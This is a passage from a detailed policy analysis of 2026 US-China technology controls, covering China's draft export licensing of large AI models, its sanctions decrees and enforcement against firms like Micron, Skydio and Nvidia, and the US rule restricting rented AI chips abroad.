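The ranking condition is the least predictable. Officials could consult Chinese or foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, and a model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it. The draft does not name the rankings, and their results often differ. A small, cheap model could need a licence because it was popular. A developer could keep a model to 1.9 trillion parameters to stay below the size threshold and still need a licence because of the model's ranking. Since the ranking counts at the time of export, a model could also leave the controlled class when rivals overtake it.

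### Chip designs and computing clusters

The chip entries cover design technology for AI processors that are made at 14 nanometres or below, or that use advanced packaging, in which chips are stacked or placed side by side on a shared base. They also cover some memory designs, including three-dimensional flash memory, according to Global Times. Withholding these designs could make it harder for foreign companies to acquire a Chinese designer's work, but it would not stop Nvidia, whose processors are better.

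Without exceptions, these entries would hurt Chinese chip designers that need foreign factories. Sending a finished chip layout to a manufacturer, known as tape-out, is a technology export when the manufacturer is abroad. MOFCOM therefore proposes automatic licences for Chinese companies that have chips made overseas.

The cluster entries cover techniques for running more than 10,000 AI processors together, if the techniques meet further technical thresholds. At that scale processors fail regularly, so the software must save progress and move work to other machines. It must also schedule when thousands of chips exchange results, to reduce idle time. Another entry covers ways of dividing a job between different kinds of chip, which Chinese developers especially need because many of them combine Nvidia hardware with domestic processors. Such methods could be useful to other countries that are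 short of the best chips, but American laboratories have less to gain from them because they already run larger clusters of better hardware.

### Registration begins at once

The catalogue entries are proposals, but Announcement 48 also introduced a registration duty that took effect the same day. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let its owner or controller become foreign. MOFCOM can extend the duty to other situations. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October.

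The exporter reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. It must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. National Law Review (2026) says registration is a filing, not an approval, so the exporter does not have to wait for officials to agree. But ChinaTalk found that no earlier revision of the catalogue imposed such a duty, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. Carnegie's analysts believe Beijing used its 2023 gallium licences for the same purpose.

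A week later, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster had an interest in calming the industry, and two well-known companies may get faster treatment than a start-up. Still, the report suggests that officials did not use registration to stop major releases in its first week.

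### One model, three ways to reach foreign customers

Suppose a Beijing company finishes a model with three trillion parameters, using no core or important data. The model would be restricted because of its size, and the company's obligations would then depend on how it reached foreign users.

A Chinese company would need a licence to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, but National Law Review points out that the weights are not yet public when the company first uploads them. In published answers reprinted by the technology site IT之家, MOFCOM promises automatic licensing for open-source AI and says exports could go ahead practically as soon as a company files. It has not yet published the procedure. After the release the weights would be exempt, but any unpublished training code or checkpoints would remain restricted.

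A company that sells **access over the internet** keeps the model on its own servers in China and charges foreign customers to send it requests, usually through an application programming interface (API). MOFCOM does not count this as exporting the model, because customers receive answers but never the weights. The same applies to apps and websites. But if the company copies the weights to a data centre in Singapore to speed up the service, it does export them. Automatic licensing may apply if the company owns the Singapore servers, but the rules are less clear if a foreign cloud provider owns them. The Chinese developer Z.AI, for example, already offers models through Amazon Web Services, and it might need an ordinary licence to offer a future restricted model this way unless the weights were already public.

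**Installation on the customer's servers.** A German bank wants to run the model in its own data centre so that its records never leave the building. The company would have to deliver the weights, which requires an export licence even if it keeps the intellectual property. Under China's existing rules for restricted technology, it would need an official letter of intent before serious negotiations and the licence before the contract could take effect. Officials could ask about the bank, delay the sale or refuse it. MOFCOM exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a customer's own device, but does not define the term.

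The company could apparently avoid the strictest of these rules by releasing the model openly first. The weights would then be in the public domain, and the company could install them at the bank without a licence. The draft would therefore subject private sales of closed models to more supervision than open releases.

These options might not be available for a prohibited technology. National Law Review notes that models trained on core data would get no automatic licence, and companies could not export them.

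### Meta's purchase of Manus

China's government had already shown that it would block transfers of AI technology to American companies. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, began in China and moved to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion. MOFCOM reviewed the sale, and the NDRC, the state planning agency, then led a security review that forced the companies to reverse it, according to ChinaTalk.

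Manus had no leading frontier model of its own and ran its agents on models from other developers, including Anthropic, so Meta mainly lost a product and an experienced team. The reversal probably did little to slow American AI, but it showed Chinese founders that moving to Singapore may not free them from Beijing's control, even after an American buyer has signed a deal.

The NDRC had to use a security review of investment. Under the new registration duty, a company must notify MOFCOM when technology in China comes under foreign ownership or control, and under the proposed catalogue a similar deal would need an export licence if the technology was restricted. ChinaTalk concludes that moving abroad would no longer help a company escape Chinese jurisdiction, which goes a little further than the announcement. National Law Review notes that the announcement does not define an "actual controller"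 or explain how it would treat the offshore holding structures that many Chinese technology companies use. It may still not cover a founder who starts a company abroad and develops everything there.

Blocking American purchases of Chinese AI start-ups could defeat part of the policy's purpose. Investors in a start-up want to know that they can sell it one day, and American technology companies are among the richest buyers. If those sales are blocked, cautious founders have a reason to leave China before they have built anything valuable. Beijing blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus, but the next comparable team may never set up in China.

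### After the comment period

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. *服務貿易發展「十五五」規劃發布*, a report published on 26 November by the Hong Kong news service etnet (2026), describes a plan for trade in services from MOFCOM and seven other ministries. The plan encourages companies to sell cloud computing and AI model services abroad in a "steady and orderly" way, while preventing technology from leaking out. The draft likewise favours selling access to a model while keeping the underlying technology at home.

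The catalogue still appeared to be a draft in early December. In *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, the Korean law firm Yulchon expected the government to settle the final scope after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, also described the changes as proposals. Law firms sometimes republish older notes, so the posting dates are weak evidence that the catalogue was still a draft.

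Three weeks without an announcement from MOFCOM would be normal in any case. The ministry took almost a year to finish the revision it proposed in December 2022, and more than six months to finish the one it proposed in January 2025. It also has little reason to hurry, because exporters must keep registering until the final catalogue takes effect. Meanwhile, developers have a reason to release their largest models before the licensing rules are final.

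### Preventing misuse or collecting leverage?

MOFCOM says it wants to keep AI under human control and stop criminals or other hostile groups from attacking important systems. It describes the revision as routine, says it consulted major companies and denies targeting any country. It also argues that other large economies control similar technologies, a claim that has some support. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign entities from using two AI models, according to a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. By early July the department had withdrawn an export-control order on Anthropic's core models, according to a later issue.

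This explanation fits the ban on malicious-code tools and the licence requirement for AI that finds security flaws well, but not the treatment of open models. Anyone, including a criminal, can download open weights, and a skilled user can remove many of the safeguards. If misuse were the main concern, officials would scrutinise open releases most closely. Instead they promise to license them automatically and reserve ordinary licensing for cases such as the German bank, whose identity and purpose they can check.

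The risk of misuse also explains little about the chip designs or the solar entries, for which protecting Chinese companies from competitors is a simpler motive. Cui Fan, a trade scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that updating the catalogue could prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. ChinaTalk also sees many of the AI entries as protecting intellectual property, and notes that Xi has described such protection as a matter of national security.

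The case that Beijing is looking for new leverage rests partly on timing. Between 13 and 19 October 2026, China also announced controls on drones, tunnel-boring machines and parts for ships that dredge the seabed. ChinaTalk's second article on the October measures (2026) suggests that regulators have been seeking new sources of pressure as other countries reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told Bloomberg that Beijing was signalling that it would not "stand still" just because relations with the West had become steadier.

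But the machinery controls mostly concern China's neighbours. The tunnelling rules are strictest for countries that have disputes with China, and ChinaTalk expects them to hit India hardest because India has been building along the disputed Himalayan border. The dredger controls could make it harder for rival claimants to build islands in the South China Sea. Neither would affect an American data centre. Beijing is widening its range of controls, but not every new control is necessarily a response to the American lead in AI.

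China has used its technology catalogue as leverage before. In 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue, which gave it a say in any sale that included TikTok's recommendation system. Announcement 48 would give officials a similar say over many more transactions. They could also use it to reward friendly countries. MOFCOM promises easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

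The draft would be a poor way to put immediate pressure on American users of Chinese AI, because MOFCOM leaves API access outside the rules. Foreign companies that use a model through an API depend on servers that its owner could switch off in minutes. The draft makes more sense as a way to protect valuable technology, learn who wants it and create powers that officials might use later. Beijing could have all three aims, and the combination would suit a cautious government because registration is a light burden and licensing is flexible.

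### What open developers could lose

Chinese developers have gained trust and users by publishing their models, often at the expense of revenue. At a press conference on 18 September, MOFCOM's assistant minister Zhang Li said that Chinese large models had passed 10 billion downloads, according to 羊城派's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). One user or automated system can download the same model many times, so this is not a count of customers. But Zhang's announcement shows that the ministry proposing the controls regards wide foreign adoption as an achievement.

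Automatic licensing would protect most of that adoption if it worked as promised. Even a short delay would be damaging, however, because models become outdated quickly. A Chinese model that was eight months behind the American frontier when finished would be ten months behind after a two-month wait for a licence. Foreign companies might also worry that Beijing could refuse to license the next version. A business that builds its products around a Chinese model can keep the weights it has, but it also wants improvements and technical support.

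Export restrictions would make it harder for Chinese developers to earn more from foreign customers. Banks, hospitals and governments often want to run a model on their own servers, and these sales would require the most permission. A developer could offer access through an API instead, but many of these customers do not want to send confidential records to China. It could also publish the model and charge for installation and support, but competitors could then offer the same service with the same weights.

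Foreigners adopt Chinese AI models partly because nobody can take them away, which is also why the models give Beijing so little leverage. If Beijing made future models harder to obtain, it would gain some power to withhold them, but fewer foreign companies would choose to rely on them. Gallium is different because factories use it up and have to order more.

A halt to new open releases would mostly raise costs for American businesses. Companies such as Polsia, which switched to a MiniMax model to save money, would eventually have to accept an outdated model or pay more for another one. OpenAI and Anthropic might gain customers. But if a Chinese laboratory took the lead, Beijing could withhold a capability that American developers lacked.

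## Sanctions and investigations against foreign companies

Beijing can also target individual foreign companies by shutting them out of the Chinese market, cutting them off from Chinese suppliers or investigating them. Since 2020 it has built up a set of laws for this purpose. It has used them mostly against arms makers and sometimes against chip companies, with little visible effect on frontier AI.

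### The laws from 2020 to 2025

MOFCOM created the Unreliable Entity List in September 2020. The ministry can list a foreign company for endangering China's security, for breaking off normal dealings with Chinese companies or for discriminating against them. Besides losing its trade and investment rights, a listed company can face fines, and its staff can lose their visas. The ministry first used the list in February 2023, against Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary, over arms sales to Taiwan. It made three designations in 2024 and 67 in 2025, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026).

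Under the blocking rules of January 2021, MOFCOM can forbid people and companies in China from complying with a foreign law that improperly restricts their business with third countries. It first used this power on 2 May 2026, when it prohibited compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil, according to CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox*.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 ranks above both sets of ministry rules and allows visa refusals, asset freezes and transaction bans. Detailed regulations issued in March 2025 also let officials seize intellectual property, according to Trivium China's *State Council bolsters anti-sanctions law*. The Foreign Ministry has used the law repeatedly over arms sales to Taiwan. In *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026), WilmerHale expected the December 2025 sanctions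 to have little practical effect because the targets again had little business or property in China.

Ordinary regulators can do more damage to a company that does sell in China. The Cyberspace Administration's security reviews cover "critical information infrastructure", such as telephone and banking networks. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the antitrust authority, can fine a company up to 10% of its previous year's sales. It can also hold up a merger between two foreign companies if they sell enough in China, without accusing either of anything. Intel gave up its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower in August 2023, after waiting 18 months for Chinese approval.

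### Two decrees in April 2026

In April 2026 the State Council extended these powers with two decrees, Decree 834 on supply chains and Decree 835 on foreign laws applied outside the country that made them. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds few new legal concepts in them and describes them as an expansion of the tools developed since 2020. Trivium China's *Caught in the Crossfire* says drafting almost certainly began in 2025, so the decrees were probably not a response to any one event that spring.

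Law firms give different dates for Decrees 834 and 835. Morgan Lewis and Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) give 7 April for Decree 834 and 13 April for Decree 835. Steptoe's *Two Regulations, One Direction* gives 7 April for both, while Baker McKenzie's *China Introduces New State Council Decrees on Supply Chain Security* has Decree 834 in effect from 31 March. Some firms probably use the date of signature and others the date of release. Premier Li Qiang signed Decree 834 on 31 March, a week before its release, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026) found that the official texts put Decree 835 into force on 7 April. State media announced it on 13 April. If this explanation is right, each decree was in force for about a week before most companies could read it.

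Under Decree 834, officials can investigate foreign companies that interrupt normal transactions or discriminate against Chinese suppliers, if this substantially harms China's supply chains. They can then restrict the company's trade, investment and visas. Trivium China thinks the wording could cover a manufacturer that leaves China, or one that withholds parts to comply with its own government's export controls. The decree also gives the state emergency powers to make companies in China, including foreign ones, produce essential goods. In June, MOFCOM issued rules in 22 articles on how it will conduct investigations, according to Xinhua's *China issues, implements rules for industrial, supply chain security investigations* (2026).

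Under Decree 835, a Chinese company can ask the Ministry of Justice to decide whether a foreign measure is "improper". The ministry makes this decision together with other ministries, based on international law, how closely the foreign state is connected with the conduct it regulates, and the harm to China. It can then forbid everyone in China to comply with the measure. Foreign organisations that "promote or participate in implementing" the measure can go on a new Malicious Entity List, which exposes them to asset freezes, fines, bans on data transfers and other penalties. Chinese companies that lose money because someone obeyed the measure can sue for damages. Violations can also lead to criminal prosecution, which is new in this body of law.

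The penalties can extend to companies that a listed organisation "actually controls". Jones Day contrasts this with US financial sanctions, which apply automatically at 50% ownership. Suppose a listed American company owns 30% of a joint venture but appoints its managers. The US test would not cover the joint venture, but Chinese officials could decide that their sanctions do, or that they don't if they wanted to keep the venture's factory open.

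### Enforcement so far

Chinese officials have already enforced Decree 835, though not against an American company. In May and August 2026, the Ministry of Justice barred people from assisting two European Union investigations, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026). The EU was investigating Nuctech, a security scanner maker, and JD.com, an online retailer, under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a law against unfair competition by companies with foreign state support. These orders are separate from MOFCOM's order of 2 May on Iranian oil, which relied on the older blocking rules.

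The US State Department's fact sheet on the decrees, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026), cites these uses of Decree 835 but none of Decree 834, and it names no company on the Malicious Entity List. The department was trying to show that the risks were real, so it would have had good reason to mention one.

Trivium China predicted in April that Beijing would test the decrees on foreign government bodies first and spare companies, to avoid scaring off investors. The two EU cases fit that forecast. But Rao argues that passing a law creates pressure to use it, because the public expects the government to carry out the threats it contains. If those threats fail to deter Washington, officials may have to either enforce the law, despite some harm to China's interests, or look weak.

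### Micron

The Cyberspace Administration opened a review of the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023, five months after the first nationwide chip controls. On 21 May it announced that Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no technical evidence. Rao writes that China has opened cybersecurity reviews of American companies that allegedly lobbied for tighter chip controls, and Micron's is the best-known example.

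Micron said in June 2023 that customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, and that about half of those sales were at risk. The sales at risk were roughly an eighth of its total revenue. That month it also promised to invest 4.3 billion yuan, about $600 million, in its packaging plant in Xi'an, which looked like an attempt to repair relations.

Micron did not win back the lost business. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China, while still selling to Chinese phone and car manufacturers. By then the AI boom had more than made up for the loss. Micron's annual revenue rose from $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023, during a slump in memory prices, to $37.4 billion in fiscal 2025.

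The restriction on Micron did China little harm, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Chinese memory makers could supply most of what Micron had sold there. It did not stop Washington from tightening its chip controls five months later. The restriction hurt Micron and helped its Chinese competitors, but it also reduced Micron's stake in the Chinese market and therefore China's future leverage over the company.

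### Skydio

Skydio, the largest American drone maker, sells drones that use AI to steer around obstacles. China's Foreign Ministry sanctioned it in October 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, although the company said its only customer there was the fire service. Skydio had moved its manufacturing out of China years before but still bought batteries from a Chinese subsidiary of the Japanese company TDK. Chinese officials visited Skydio's suppliers, and the battery shipments stopped.

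Skydio began rationing batteries to one per drone and told customers it did not expect new suppliers until the following spring. China's Ministry of Commerce also put the company on the Unreliable Entity List in April 2025, then suspended that measure in May as part of a tariff deal.

China's sanctions hurt Skydio by cutting off its battery supplier. Sanctions under the same law did little harm to most of the arms makers China targeted, because they do not depend on one Chinese factory for an essential part. The damage to Skydio was immediate but temporary, since drone batteries are much easier to replace than dysprosium.

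### Nvidia

China's market regulator, SAMR, opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia on 9 December 2024, a week after the United States announced new chip controls. The case concerns Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. SAMR had approved the deal in 2020 on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American export controls later stopped Nvidia from selling them its best chips, so the company may have been unable to satisfy both governments.

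On 15 September 2025, while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid, SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. It did not specify the conduct at fault and imposed no fine at that stage. The White House said after the Busan summit that China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

Nvidia could have afforded even the maximum fine, which was 10% of annual sales. SAMR has usually counted only sales in China, and Nvidia's sales in China and Hong Kong were $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. A 10% fine would have been $1.7 billion, or about nine days of Nvidia's profit that year. A fine based on worldwide sales would have been about $13 billion. The measurable effect of the case was a fall of about 2.5% in Nvidia's share price on the day it opened. The timing of both announcements suggests that Beijing wanted something to bargain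 with in trade talks, though officials presented the case as ordinary law enforcement.

### TechInsights

The Canadian company TechInsights takes chips apart and publishes what it finds. In 2023 it showed that SMIC had made a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, and it later found components from Taiwan and South Korea in Huawei's AI chips. These reports help American officials judge whether their export controls are working.

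MOFCOM put TechInsights and its subsidiaries on the Unreliable Entity List on 9 October 2025, the day it announced the wider rare-earth controls. The ministry barred people and organisations in China from doing business with the company, and specifically from giving it information. TechInsights is privately owned and does not publish its accounts, so outsiders cannot measure its losses. But it continued its work on Huawei, publishing an analysis of the processor in the new Mate 80 phone in December 2025. Anyone can buy a Huawei phone and send it to Canada for analysis, but market data and interviews from inside China are harder to replace.

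### American AI laboratories have little to lose in China

There is no confirmed case of Beijing sanctioning OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading American AI laboratory under these laws. On 5 August 2026, however, MOFCOM put seven American organisations on its Countermeasures List, and CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* describes them as technology companies and an NGO active in advanced technology. They could include an AI developer, but drone companies are at least as likely, because MOFCOM tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States on the same day.

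China has taken other measures against large companies whose businesses include developing frontier models. SAMR opened an antitrust case against Google in February 2025, just as new American tariffs took effect, and had dropped it by September, according to the Financial Times. The case reportedly concerned Google's Android phone software, not its AI models. The order to reverse Meta's purchase of Manus directly affected Meta's AI business, but it relied on Chinese investment rules.

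A Chinese trade ban would cost OpenAI and Anthropic almost nothing, because they have already left the market. OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they are based. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

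Decree 835 gives officials a legal argument for listing such companies anyway. Trivium China thinks the rule against "promoting" foreign measures could cover lobbying, and Anthropic has publicly called for tighter chip controls. But a listing would be mostly symbolic unless Chinese officials could find assets to freeze or suppliers to cut off, as they did with Skydio. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI had hired the Chinese manufacturer Luxshare to assemble a consumer device. Ordering Luxshare to stop work could delay that device without affecting model training. Data centres also contain Chinese electrical equipment, but AI companies often get it through builders and cloud providers, so a ban on supplying one of them would be hard to enforce.

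Beijing may have more influence over the people who work at these laboratories. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and many of them probably have family there. Another State Council decree, number 841, lets border officials deny entry to people covered by Chinese countermeasures. It also allows exit bans on Chinese citizens who break export-control or technology-transfer rules. Beijing is not known to have used the decree against an American laboratory's staff. Doing so could discourage some researchers from working in the United States, but it could also persuade others never to return to China.

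Chip companies are much easier to hurt. Qualcomm, which designs processors for phones, earned nearly half its revenue from customers based in China in fiscal 2024. But these companies are also the most likely to argue in Washington for looser export controls, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang does. If Beijing punishes them too hard, it damages its best advocates in the United States and gives them less reason to argue for access to the Chinese market. An investigation that stays open for years may therefore be more useful to Beijing than a heavy fine.

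### Obeying two governments

Companies that operate in both the United States and China can find it impossible to obey both countries' laws. Suppose an American manufacturer has agreed to sell $20 million of equipment to a Chinese factory, and BIS then puts the factory on the Entity List. If the manufacturer delivers without a licence, it risks an American civil fine of up to twice the value of the sale, or $40 million, and could lose its own right to export. If it refuses to deliver, the factory can sue it in a Chinese court, which can collect damages from the manufacturer's offices and bank accounts in China. Chinese officials could also investigate the manufacturer for interrupting normal transactions.

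Steptoe cites a published case from 2024 in which a Chinese company won such a lawsuit, recovering money from a foreign customer that had stopped paying because of US sanctions. The firm suggests that companies ask either government for an exemption, and warns them not to cite foreign sanctions as the reason for ending a contract if they have other commercial reasons. If many companies follow this advice, China will have trouble proving violations, even though the companies will still be obeying American law, which the decree was supposed to prevent.

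Supply-chain checks create a similar conflict. The US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act presumes that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour, so importers have to trace where their materials come from. Decree 834 restricts collecting supply-chain information in China in ways that break other Chinese laws. Jones Day thinks this provision is aimed mainly at people who gather sensitive data for foreign sanctions, and Steptoe agrees that it does not prohibit ordinary audits. Chinese suppliers may still refuse to answer questions because they cannot be sure what officials will allow.

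After the clothing company H&M published a statement about forced labour and its sourcing, Chinese state media attacked it and it lost business in China. Harris Sliwoski's *China’s New Supply Chain Security Rules Raise the Risks for Foreign Companies* argues that officials could now apply this kind of pressure formally, through investigations and legal penalties.

### The American advisory of 30 November 2026

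On 30 November 2026 the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative jointly warned American businesses about six Chinese decrees. "All U.S. companies with business-related interests in China should be concerned," they wrote (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*). They found "a significant deterioration in China's investment climate" and warned that shareholders, staff and their close relatives could face lawsuits, prosecution or travel bans.

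| Decree | In force from | What the agencies warned about |
|---|---|---|
| 834 | 31 March | Penalties for moving supply chains or auditing suppliers |
| 835 | 7 April | Penalties for obeying foreign sanctions and export controls |
| 839 | 15 June | Penalties for reducing dependence on Chinese minerals, including magnets |
| 837 | 1 July | Limits on moving capital, technology, data and technical staff abroad |
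| 841 | 15 September | Refused visas, entry bans and exit bans |
| 842 | 15 October | Cancelled protection for foreign chip designs, or licensing without the owner's consent in an emergency |

EconoTimes reported the dates from the official Chinese texts. Decree 842 could matter to companies that design AI chips, but a licence to copy a circuit layout would not help China much without factories able to make the chip.

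The agencies described what the decrees could allow, which is broader than what officials have done with them. The clearest example is the advisory's warning that Beijing could punish diversification. EconoTimes points out that Decree 834 encourages companies to develop diverse supply channels. Both may be accurate, since the decree can encourage Chinese companies to find more suppliers and still give officials grounds to punish a foreign company for leaving. The conflict between the two countries' laws was not new. The Washington Times (2023) reported an earlier American notice warning that China's sanctions law could force companies to choose between Chinese and American rules.

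A senior State Department official said the warning to US companies about risks in China followed a review of Chinese law and had nothing to do with the controversy over Nvidia or Trump's meetings with Xi (The Korea Times, *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks in China*, 2026). The warning requires nothing of American companies (Martin, *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*). An index of Chinese shares traded in the United States fell 1.5% that Monday, but China also announced export controls on humanoid robots that day, and Washington had announced new tariffs a few days earlier.

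The next day, in a statement carried by Xinhua, a MOFCOM spokesperson called the advisory a smear and said the decrees were defensive and not directed at any country. The spokesperson also said that companies that follow Chinese law have nothing to worry about. That assurance does not help a company whose own government forbids it to comply. The spokesperson blamed the risks to business on American restrictions, including the new rule on rented computing power and the US Treasury's sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets.

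### Investment and jobs

Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that MOFCOM also cited a US-China Business Council survey in which 92% of American companies reported profits in China and 95% called their operations there important to their global competitiveness. The survey covered 175 companies and appeared in June, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. advierte de mayores riesgos legales y económicos para sus empresas* (2026). Three of the six decrees had not yet taken effect, and the survey excluded companies that had already left China. World Journal reported that the Foreign Ministry added that nearly 4,800 foreign companies had increased their investment in China in the first half of 2026, but that figure does not show how many had reduced it.

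According to MOFCOM's own statistics, foreign direct investment in China fell 39%, from 1.23 trillion yuan in 2022 to about 748 billion in 2025. Sanctions cannot explain most of this drop. China's property slump, weak consumer spending and stronger local competitors all made investment less attractive, and Washington restricted some of it. Nobody has separated the effect of Chinese sanctions from these other causes.

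Sanctions on foreign companies could still put many people in China out of work. Chinese officials say foreign-invested companies provide more than 30 million jobs, so losing even 1% of them would eliminate more than 300,000. Beijing's choice of targets has limited this risk so far, because the arms makers it sanctioned employed almost nobody in China and Micron kept its Xi'an plant. A sanction severe enough to worry the whole American technology industry would have to hit companies with many more Chinese workers, such as Apple and its suppliers.

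## November 2026: the decision to delay retaliation over rented chips

On 16 November 2026 the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. China threatened countermeasures the next day. It could have retaliated simply by letting its suspended ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States return on 28 November. Instead, officials extended the suspension on 24 November. In December 2024, by contrast, Beijing had responded to new US chip controls within a day by imposing that same ban.

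### The truce extension of 9 November

Beijing had agreed to extend the trade truce well before the new chip rule. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the extension would last two months, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). It put off settling the main disputes over tariffs, Chinese purchases, rare earths and technology. American officials were already complaining that rare-earth deliveries were falling short, and Bessent raised this again with Vice Premier He Lifeng in early November.

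On 9 November MOFCOM extended its pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027. China also continued to suspend its additional 24% tariff on American goods and its port fees on American ships, as ABC Color's *China suspende hasta enero los controles a la exportación de minerales estratégicos* (2026) reports. These steps carried out the September agreement and came a week before the chip rule, so they cannot show how Beijing reacted to the rule. But MOFCOM had not yet announced what would happen to the gallium ban.

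### Why the rule came out that week

American politics largely explains the timing. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. About a week later, news outlets reported an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. American authorities suspect her of spying for China, which calls the accusation groundless. Since 2024, American authorities had been investigating whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China. The company and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

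Huang's resignation removed Washington's best-known opponent of chip controls. On 13 November Bessent complained on television that the Commerce Department had still not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule three days later. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that, according to the BIS announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. The rule runs to 132 pages, so officials had probably drafted most of it before the scandal gave its supporters a chance to push it through.

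### What the rule covers

Since 2023 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes guidance from May confirming that the requirement covers foreign subsidiaries. But a Chinese company could apparently rent the same chips in someone else's data centre in Malaysia, because renting them involved no shipment to the company. BIS had once advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service.

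Under the new rule, anyone supplying chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States needs a licence if they know the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.

BIS measures that amount in total processing performance (TPP), which for one chip is

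TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An Nvidia H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832. It takes 758 H200s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, to exceed the threshold of 12 million, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A developer with 757 H200s running at 40% of peak speed would need more than a year to train a model as large as the biggest one China had released by October. The threshold therefore allows experiments and small services, but not training at the frontier.

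Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 2,000 H200s and rents 800 of them to several Chinese customers. Together those customers have access to about 12.7 million TPP, so the data centre needs a licence. It could rent them 750 chips without one. It could not avoid the licence requirement by moving half the chips to a second site and running both as a single system, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres.

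Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from the rule taking effect to obtain a licence, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, so the deadline is 17 February 2027. BIS promises to consider applications case by case.

Suppliers also have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the operator will not tell them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. The rule also covers a foreign company that uses the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese one, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by hiring an intermediary.

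There are two important gaps:

- **Recommendation systems.** Chinese companies may still rent chips to rank products, videos or advertisements, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, so it does not cover a chatbot.
- **Data centres in the United States.** Chips installed there have never left the country, and the rule covers only exported ones. Chinese companies can therefore still rent computing power in America, although Washington would find it easier to watch them there or cut them off.

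A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. BIS thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert chips from these five countries, and it can add other countries to the list. Recipients with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it is still subject to the limit on renting to Chinese customers.

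The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design their own AI chips and have them made abroad. BIS presumes that logic chips made with advanced processes are AI chips for data centres. Factories used to have several ways to show otherwise, including vouching for the features of the finished chip. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule removes two of these ways and narrows others when the designer is Chinese, so BIS will generally have to approve or authorise the designer. A month earlier, MOFCOM had proposed automatic licences for Chinese companies that send designs to foreign factories, so US restrictions are now the main obstacle to that business.

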